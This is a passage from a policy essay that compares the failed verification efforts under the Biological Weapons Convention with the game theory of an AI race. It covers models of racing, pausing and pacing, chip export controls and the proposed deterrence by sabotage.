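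The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory but had no right to inspect it. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private and visited several sites in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then found that most of the Sverdlovsk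 victims had been living or working in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound at the time.

Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Ward reports that by the late 1990s Russian diplomats were again blaming tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

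### Why the verification protocol failed

In 1991 the first Bush administration blocked formal talks on adding inspections to the BWC, arguing that an international body could not verify the ban. It accepted only a technical study. The Clinton administration shared these doubts but thought that greater openness would deter some violations. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a 218-page compromise text. It would have required states to declare certain facilities, accept visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

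On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and the whole approach behind it. Some fifty countries, nearly all the participants, had just called for the talks to be completed, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The talks required consensus and collapsed within weeks.

In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley argued that only a limited number of plants can make the ingredients of chemical weapons economically. Because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive, those plants need recognisable equipment, so an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and that the number kept changing.

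Inspectors would therefore have visited only some of the declared sites, which were themselves only some of the relevant ones. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them and receives 25 visits a year. Each declared site has a 5 per cent chance of a visit each year, but the average across all relevant sites is only 0.25 per cent. A state with something to hide would put it in one of the 9,500 undeclared sites. Mahley added that most visits would go to the countries least likely to be cheating, those with large biotechnology industries.

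He also argued that visits could do harm. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and its layout can reveal why it is more efficient than its rivals. Rivals could also make false accusations that were expensive to disprove. The American drug industry opposed routine visits for similar reasons. The US government also had secrets, since it ran the largest declared biological defence programme. Weeks later The New York Times reported on undisclosed parts of that programme, which some arms control experts thought came close to violating the BWC.

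Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Another critic, the former ambassador James Leonard, thought that even an imperfect protocol would make the United States safer, according to the published text of Mahley's congressional testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Mahley's arithmetic is hard to dispute for routine visits, but it is a weaker argument against investigations, because a right to investigate suspicious outbreaks might have settled the question of Sverdlovsk within months. Mahley also conceded that the protocol text included some American demands on biodefence, so the United States was partly responsible for the gaps he complained about.

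Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without the American withdrawal. Russia wanted the protocol to set quantities of each agent below which a laboratory would be presumed innocent. These thresholds would have replaced the test of purpose with what Ward calls "safe harbors" for weapons work. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to abolish the Australia Group, an informal club of countries that coordinate their controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. Any one of these states could have blocked agreement. Ward is probably right about the deadlock, but he infers Russia's motives from its proposals and its record. Because the United States withdrew, none of these governments ever had to take the blame for blocking a text that nearly everyone else supported.

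### The working group in 2025 and 2026

Members avoided negotiating on verification for the next two decades. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, again by consensus, with verification as one of its seven topics. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chairman circulated that October, proposed another working group to study declarations, visits and investigations and report to the review conference after next. The draft did not propose any inspections, though it would have increased the treaty's support staff from four to seven.

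The group didn't agree on the draft in 2025 and continued its work into 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports on the August meeting, most delegations broadly supported the text, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned whether new measures should be "legally-binding". A United Nations transcript shows that on the last day the delegations accepted Dutch wording on part of what the verification talks would cover. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that they remained far apart on export controls, which had also divided them in 2001.

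By the end of the meeting, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but all of it is provisional until they agree on the whole report. They have five days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". If they succeed and the new group keeps to the schedule in the 2025 draft, it will report in 2032, sixty years after the treaty opened for signature.

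### What accounts for the difference

Timing explains why the original BWC had no inspectors. In 1972 the Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors for any weapon, including the missiles covered by SALT I. By the time negotiators finished the CWC in 1992, the INF Treaty had made inspections normal and the Cold War was over. But timing can't explain why nobody added inspectors to the BWC later. In 1991 and 1992 the first Bush administration accepted inspectors for chemical weapons while refusing to negotiate about inspectors for biological weapons, so it must have seen some difference between the two technologies.

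The most important difference was probably the quantity of material needed, as Mahley described. To fight a war with chemical weapons, an army needs thousands of tonnes of them, along with factories and depots that are hard to hide. Inspectors can weigh such a stockpile and watch its destruction. Biological agents reproduce, so a state could destroy its whole stock and grow another from a small sample. But a programme's size alone doesn't determine whether inspectors can verify a ban. The Soviet biological programme was enormous, and satellites could photograph its buildings without showing what they were for. This matters for AI, whose largest data centres are also easy to see. The chemical inspectors did well with large declared stockpiles but badly with the small amounts used in Salisbury.

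Western governments were willing to accept a biological weapons ban they could not check because they saw little military use for the weapons. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because his advisers considered them slow and unpredictable and the country already had nuclear weapons. Western governments took chemical weapons more seriously and insisted on inspections. Soviet leaders valued biological weapons more highly than the West did, and the treaty gave other governments no way to find this out. CBW Events credits the BWC with a major part in keeping such weapons from spreading widely, which may be true, but governments that saw little use for them would mostly have gone without them anyway.

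Commercial secrecy was also an obstacle, but one that governments had overcome before. Chemical companies had secrets to protect too, yet they helped design the CWC's inspections and tested them in their own plants, because they had a bad reputation to repair and exports to lose. Drug companies had less to gain from a protocol and thought they had more to lose. Still, better protection for trade secrets would not have won over the US government. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful information.

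Iraq's experience casts some doubt on that claim. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors had compared quantities with purposes, as the BWC's definition requires. But they could demand records and enter almost any building because Iraq had lost a war, and no country has voluntarily accepted inspections like that.

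## Does a race make restraint irrational?

Opponents of limits on AI doubt that an undefeated rival would ever accept inspections as intrusive as those in Iraq. Their doubt is one premise of the race argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The rival will not stop, whatever we do.
2. Coming second would be worse for us than sharing the risk of a disaster.
3. Nobody could check whether the rival was keeping a promise to hold back.
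4. Stopping would therefore cost us the race and protect no one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher). In October 2025 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the race argument against a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant tasks. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", citing the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. But Alibaba announced its plan while American companies were racing too, so it is weak evidence of what China would do if both countries agreed to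 stop.

The race argument's conclusion is about stopping alone. Several researchers have used game theory to study both stopping alone and stopping together. Nobody has observed a race to superintelligence, so the researchers assume the payoffs and risks and work out what rational players would do. Most of their models support the race argument, but several also find that rivals could rationally stop or slow down together.

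### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of how competition can undermine safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the outcome depends on four things:

- Capability is a team's skill at building AI. Each team has a random value between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety, s, is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
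- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI first, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster.
- The number of teams is n.

In a model of an AI race, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. When the teams have similar capabilities, one team can easily overtake the others by lowering its safety level.

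If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses the same safety level in equilibrium:

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 2, and both start out completely safe. If one team cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about 0.05. But it is also 0.1 less safe in the half of races it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.05 that cancels the gain. Neither team benefits from cutting safety, so both stay safe and the risk of disaster is zero.

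With five teams, the same cut still adds about 0.05 to a team's chance of winning, but the loss from lower safety is only 0.02, because each team expects to win just one race in five. The teams keep cutting until safety falls to 0.4. A win is then worth only 0.4, so the extra chance of winning is worth 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, no more than the loss. The risk of disaster at that point is 60 per cent.

In a second version, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability x chooses safety of x ÷ (en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. With two teams and the same numbers as before, a team with capability 2 is completely safe and one with capability 1 is only half safe. The more capable team always wins, and its average capability is 4/3, so the average risk is one-third.

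In a third version, every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, the second team loses nothing by dropping all precautions, so it does, and the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. A leader that is ahead by 0.25 runs a 75 per cent risk of disaster. With two teams, the average risk over all possible gaps is 42 per cent.

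The formulas give the following risks of disaster when the capability range is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In the equilibrium of the five-team race without information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and wins a fifth of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.08. If one team went back to complete safety while the others did not, it would win only about 3 per cent of races and its payoff would fall to 0.03. The overall risk would barely change, from 60 to 58 per cent, so stopping alone would protect almost no one. But if all five teams chose complete safety, each would win as often as before and get 0.2, two and a half times its equilibrium payoff. A binding agreement would therefore be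 very attractive to every team.

The model also assumes most of the race argument's second premise. A team's payoff from a disaster is 0, and with an enmity of 1, so is its payoff from a rival's safe success. Losing to its worst enemy is therefore as bad for a team as human extinction, which is a strange assumption for a technology that might kill everyone.

The number of competitors also matters in a more recent model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Merging firms or limiting their resources can help in some circumstances, so persuading one firm to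 drop out may not be the only remedy for such a race.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. That would complicate treaties, which usually require states to reveal what they are doing. But their formulas contain exceptions. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 0.5, the risk falls from 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 67 per cent when each also knows the other's.

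Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that the exception is broader than this. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. They therefore let the chance of winning depend on the size of a state's lead and on the "decisiveness" of the race, m:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

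The lead is the difference between the two states' scores. If m is 1, a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time. If m is 6, it wins 95 per cent of the time, so a small sacrifice of safety can raise its chance of winning by much more.

If rival states learn each other's capabilities and find that they are far apart, neither has much reason to cut corners on safety, but if they find that they are close, both do. States are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own, unless the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at m = 6, where m measures how decisive the race is. Complete ignorance is never riskier than knowing only one's own capability, but this is little use as advice, since no government can avoid learning about its own programme.

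Cold War examples illustrate these effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about production. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented some of the build-up. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance can't have been the main cause. New information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed Americans that the two countries were closer than they had believed. President Eisenhower then sped up a satellite project he had treated as a low priority.

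The atomic bomb may be an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the bomb and kept its work secret. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to promote the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Germany and the Western powers were at war by the time the estimates narrowed, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness and their effects cannot be separated.

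Whether a wide gap makes a race safer depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when, over the course of a race, a state will deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing state won't use a risky technology until it catches up. If they are strongly hostile, however, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. A state desperate not to lose may gamble because it is far behind.

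### When a disaster is worse than losing

The basic payoff table for a race gave a lone racer 4 because it left out accidents. Suppose instead that racing carries a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that leaves every state, including the winner, with −16. A state that races alone now expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2, so mutual restraint, which yields 3, is stable. Even a 5 per cent risk would remove the temptation to race, because racing alone would then yield 3, the same as mutual restraint.

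The disaster also strikes a state that holds back while its rival races. What that state should do depends on whether its own racing would add to the danger. These are its payoffs:

| | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 3 | −1.6 |
| It races, and a second racer adds no danger | 2 | −0.7 |
| It races, and a second racer adds a separate 10 per cent risk | 2 | −2.2 |

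In the coordination game, a second racer adds no danger, so a state whose rival is racing does better by racing too. But if each racer adds a separate 10 per cent risk, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent when both race, and restraint is better whatever the rival does. The claim that stopping protects no one is therefore an assumption about the technology. It is plausible if only the first system matters and the rival would build it just as soon and as carelessly anyway, but much less plausible if either country could lose control of its own system, or if the rival is hurrying because a competitor is close behind.

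An actual race is no safer, though, when both sides' systems may be dangerous. A state's restraint would do more good in that case, but the state would have less reason to choose it. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, each state spent less on safety because part of the benefit went to its rival. In their model without information, equilibrium safety can fall by half if both states' precautions count equally and enmity is at its maximum.

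People who want the United States to race often assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that under these assumptions a race would make great-power war more likely, since a state that expected to lose everything would have a strong reason to attack first. They add the risks of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy, and conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", which is essentially the coordination game. A government that thinks the risk of losing control is tiny could still reject this conclusion, but it would have to explain why a rival that expected defeat would not attack first.

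### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues try to calculate how bad a disaster must be before a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner has been racing, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, which does harm C to both states. Unlike in the 2013 model, C can be greater than 1, so a disaster can be far worse than defeat.

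Suppose two equally capable states compete when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time, but the risk of disaster reduces the value of each win to 0.85 − 0.15C. When C is about 1.6, racing alone also has an expected payoff of 0.5. Above that level, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause. Pausing while the other races is worthwhile only at a far higher C, because the paused state usually loses and still faces the risk of disaster.

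The formulas in the paper give these thresholds for equally capable states:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

With the numbers in the top row, both states race if C, the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win, is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, either joint racing or a joint pause is stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. A disaster that killed most of humanity would surely put C above 9, at least for a government that valued its citizens' lives. But governments act on what they believe, and one that doubts the 15 per cent risk may race at any of these values.

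An unequal race can be harder to stop. Suppose one state has a lead of 0.2, so it would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader pauses but the laggard races if C lies between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader expects to win and doesn't want to risk a disaster, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". It supports the race argument's first premise, that the rival will not stop, but only for a leader whose rival does not fear a disaster enough to pause.

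The result about pausing alone depends on the model's odd definition of "pausing" as developing with complete safety. A state that pauses still beats a racing rival 18 per cent of the time in the equal contest described above, and that chance of a safe victory is the only reason to pause alone. If a paused state could never win, racing would be better by 0.425 however terrible the disaster, because the rival's racing would create the same 15 per cent risk anyway. A real moratorium would be closer to this case, at least while it lasted. The model supports a mutual pause more strongly than a unilateral one, but a pause that stopped all progress would also delay the benefits that the model counts as a safe win.

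The 15 per cent figure is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes from advanced AI in general, not how much of that danger came from racing. In the model, the figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If it were 5 per cent, the threshold for keeping to a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, while the threshold for pausing alone would fall from 8.9 to 5.2. The second threshold would fall because racing would bring a smaller head start, giving a state that pauses alone a better chance of winning.

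Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision by two unified governments, though they acknowledge that a real race would unfold over years. Other researchers have tried to account for time. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the returns states earn along the way and their beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a series of interactions. Time matters to the race argument because a state that can watch its rival and change course doesn't have to rely entirely on one promise.

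### Pacing a race that lasts for years

Fudenberg and Koh study such a race between two firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (its top speed). Its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.4, safety research advances at 40 per cent of the firms' top speed.

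There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face an ongoing danger of a disaster that would end all their profits, and the danger may grow as the leader gets further ahead of safety. If the firms pause, the danger continues until safety research catches up with the systems that are already too capable.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, their profits therefore grow at α − β. If both pace, they keep level with the safety threshold and their profits grow more slowly, at g × (α − β). Pacing pays at least as well as racing if the risk it avoids is at least as large as the growth it gives up:

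effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant yearly rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual danger does, which may rise over time. Suppose g is 0.4 and α − β is 0.10 a year. Profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 4 per cent if both pace. Pacing lowers growth by 6 percentage points, so it is worth at least as much as racing when the effective hazard is 6 per cent a year or more.

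This is also the lower of two cutoffs that determine which behaviour is stable. The higher one is (1 − g) × α, the growth a leading firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.05, the leader's profits would grow at 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.05 = 1 per cent a year if it slowed down alone, instead of 10 per cent. Slowing down alone would be worthwhile only if the hazard were above 9 per cent.

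| Effective hazard in this example | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 6% a year | Racing only |
| From 6% to 9% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 9% a year | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both firms |

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one simulated race, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing got 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it raced from the start. The loss was only about 1.5 per cent, but it made slowing down irrational for a firm sure that its rival would never reciprocate.

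In the low-risk case, these firms would keep racing even at a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year, which implies a 39 per cent chance of a disaster within ten years (1 − e^(−0.5)). They accept this risk because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. A government that made firms liable for that harm, or valued its own survival more than a firm values its profits, might therefore choose to pace where firms would keep racing.

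Faster safety research also favours pacing, because it reduces the growth that the firms give up. If g rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the lower cutoff falls from 6 to 3 per cent and the higher one from 9 to 4.5 per cent. But pacing has to begin before the firms get too far ahead of the safety threshold. Otherwise, waiting for it to catch up would sacrifice so much growth, and leave the firms exposed for so long, that the leader prefers to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so their model omits the possibility that firms could spend more on safety or that safety researchers may need more capable systems to study.

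Two firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. The threat is credible in the sense that each firm does best by racing if the other is racing. But Barrett's objection about renegotiation applies here too, because after a breach both firms would gain by agreeing to return to pacing.

The threat also works only if the firms can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh test this by assuming that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed delay, until it deploys the model it has been developing internally. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead equal to (1 − g) times the length of the delay. With g at 0.4 and a delay of half a year, the lead would be 0.3 years of progress at full speed, which the rival could never win back if both then raced.

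How much delay the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the danger. With the figures above, a constant hazard above the safety threshold and future profits discounted at 15 per cent a year, their condition gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 6.2% a year | About 7 months |
| 6.5% a year | About 19 months |
| 8% a year | More than 9 years |
| 9% a year or more | Any delay |

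The race argument's third premise is therefore strongest when the danger is barely large enough to justify pacing. If the danger is below 6 per cent, the firms would rather race even with perfect transparency. Pacing can be stable above 9 per cent even if firms never see each other's unreleased models.

More information helps in this model, while Armstrong and colleagues found that it usually adds danger. The results differ mainly because the players can do different things with the information. In a single race, a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions. In a race that lasts for years, a firm that quickly learns a rival has sped up can respond before the rival's lead becomes too large, and expecting that response gives the rival a reason not to speed up.

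## Can competition keep a dangerous technology safe?

Models of an AI race mostly show how rivalry leads careful players to take risks. Supporters of competition reply that rivalry can also reduce danger. Unlike a treaty, competition doesn't require a rival's consent.

### Spending a lead on safety

In 2024, Aschenbrenner dismissed hopes for a safety treaty, though he wanted international rules eventually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his argument that a "healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down at the critical moment, do more work to make its systems safe, and then press other countries to accept a safety regime. In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, which supports the first part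 of his argument.

Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They can train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation, and adopt techniques that American companies have already paid to test.

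Other groups may not be far behind China, because many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by about three months on average. That estimate is now old, and today's lag may be closer to China's, since Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models.

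Suppose the American lead is worth 6.5 months of progress at full speed. If American developers slow to a fraction s of full speed while Chinese developers continue at a fraction v, then:

months until the lead is gone = 6.5 ÷ (v − s)

extra time for safety work = months until the lead is gone × (1 − s)

| American speed (s) | Chinese speed (v) | Months until the lead is gone | Extra months for safety work |
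|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 26 | 13 |

If China keeps going at full speed, the Americans' lead gives them a total of 6.5 months of delay, however they spread it out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The present lead would cover about half of one year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety research advances at 40 per cent of the developers' top speed, it would catch up by only 2.6 months of frontier progress during a 6.5-month pause.

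The third row is more hopeful, and ChinaTalk gives reasons to expect something like it. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have no new ones to learn from during that time. Giving up computing power would also set a company back less than it might seem, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If a year of progress required four times as much compute, a company that gave up half of its compute would fall only six months behind. However, holding back releases would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, and nobody has tested how much Chinese progress depends on American progress.

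Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's plan on political grounds. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. And the government would have to want to use its lead to work on safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

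It is also unclear what the lead consists of. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too. If it would not lead to domination, the United States has less to lose by slowing down. He doubts that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh those other factors.

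### Denying rivals chips

A country can make its lead last longer by slowing its rival, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it slows its own development. These two policies are compatible in the calculation above, since a lower v gives the leader more time, although The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a tension between slowing down and trying to widen the lead.

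The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In 2023 it extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Officials confirmed in May 2026 that this rule was still in force, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The US government has loosened other controls. In November 2025 it suspended a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year (Federal Register, 2025). Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell certain chips to China. Officials would now judge each licence application separately instead of presuming they would refuse it. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and buyers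 had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). On 16 November the US government issued a rule to restrict this access. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. They also need one for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling.

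The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts as about 15,800 units. The limit therefore equals about 750 such chips, which is also the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full capacity they would take about five months to perform 10^25 FLOP, which is well below the compute used to train the largest models. A Chinese company could still rent small amounts at separate sites, but linked data centres count as one towards the limit.

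If China's computing capacity doubles every year, losing a quarter of it would set the total back by about five months (log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 years). That would be a useful addition to a lead of six or seven months. The real effect will probably be smaller, since the rule requires licences for remote access rather than banning it.

The record of earlier controls is mixed. Chinese companies complain of a chip shortage, and China remains behind. But Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Singh also reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that four Chinese companies trained their latest models on chips they could not legally import. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls.

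Restrictions can also make China more determined to build its own chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the United States would benefit from selling more American chips to China. The Chinese government called the November rule "economic coercion" and promised to protect its interests. The Montreal Protocol also used trade restrictions, but any country could escape them by joining the treaty and accepting its limits. China cannot regain access to American chips by accepting limits on AI, so the controls may slow its AI work without giving it a reason to be careful.

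### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of rivalry in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and could go as far as bombing data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

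The idea has some advantages over trying to stay ahead. A state that is behind can stop the leader instead of gambling on catching up. Data centres are also hard to protect because they are large and depend on outside power.

In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but a state sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act before the rival succeeds, while the rival's intentions and progress are still uncertain. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, so a state might do the same if it saw its rival pulling decisively ahead.

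A state's threat to sabotage a rival's project is hardest to believe early on, and by the time it becomes believable, both sides are close to war. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the state thinks that the project has a 10 per cent chance of bringing the rival dominance, that sabotage would stop it half the time, and that war would be as bad as domination. Sabotage would reduce the chance of domination by 5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of it starting a war is below 5 per cent. If the project's chance of success rises to 80 per cent, the state should accept a risk of war of up to 40 per cent.

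Sabotage may also lead a country to hide its programme. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then greatly expanded the secret enrichment work that inspectors found ten years later. An AI developer might respond by spreading its computers over many hidden sites, which would make a later agreement harder to check. The threat of sabotage might be more useful as a punishment for breaking an agreement, because both sides would know in advance which activities would provoke it. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals of this kind for cooperation between the United States and China.

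### Letting companies compete on safety

Competition between companies has made some dangerous technologies safer. Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers before insuring them. It lost money when a boiler it insured exploded, so it had reason to learn which designs were dangerous. AI customers also have reason to avoid a system that leaks their data or attacks other people's computers.

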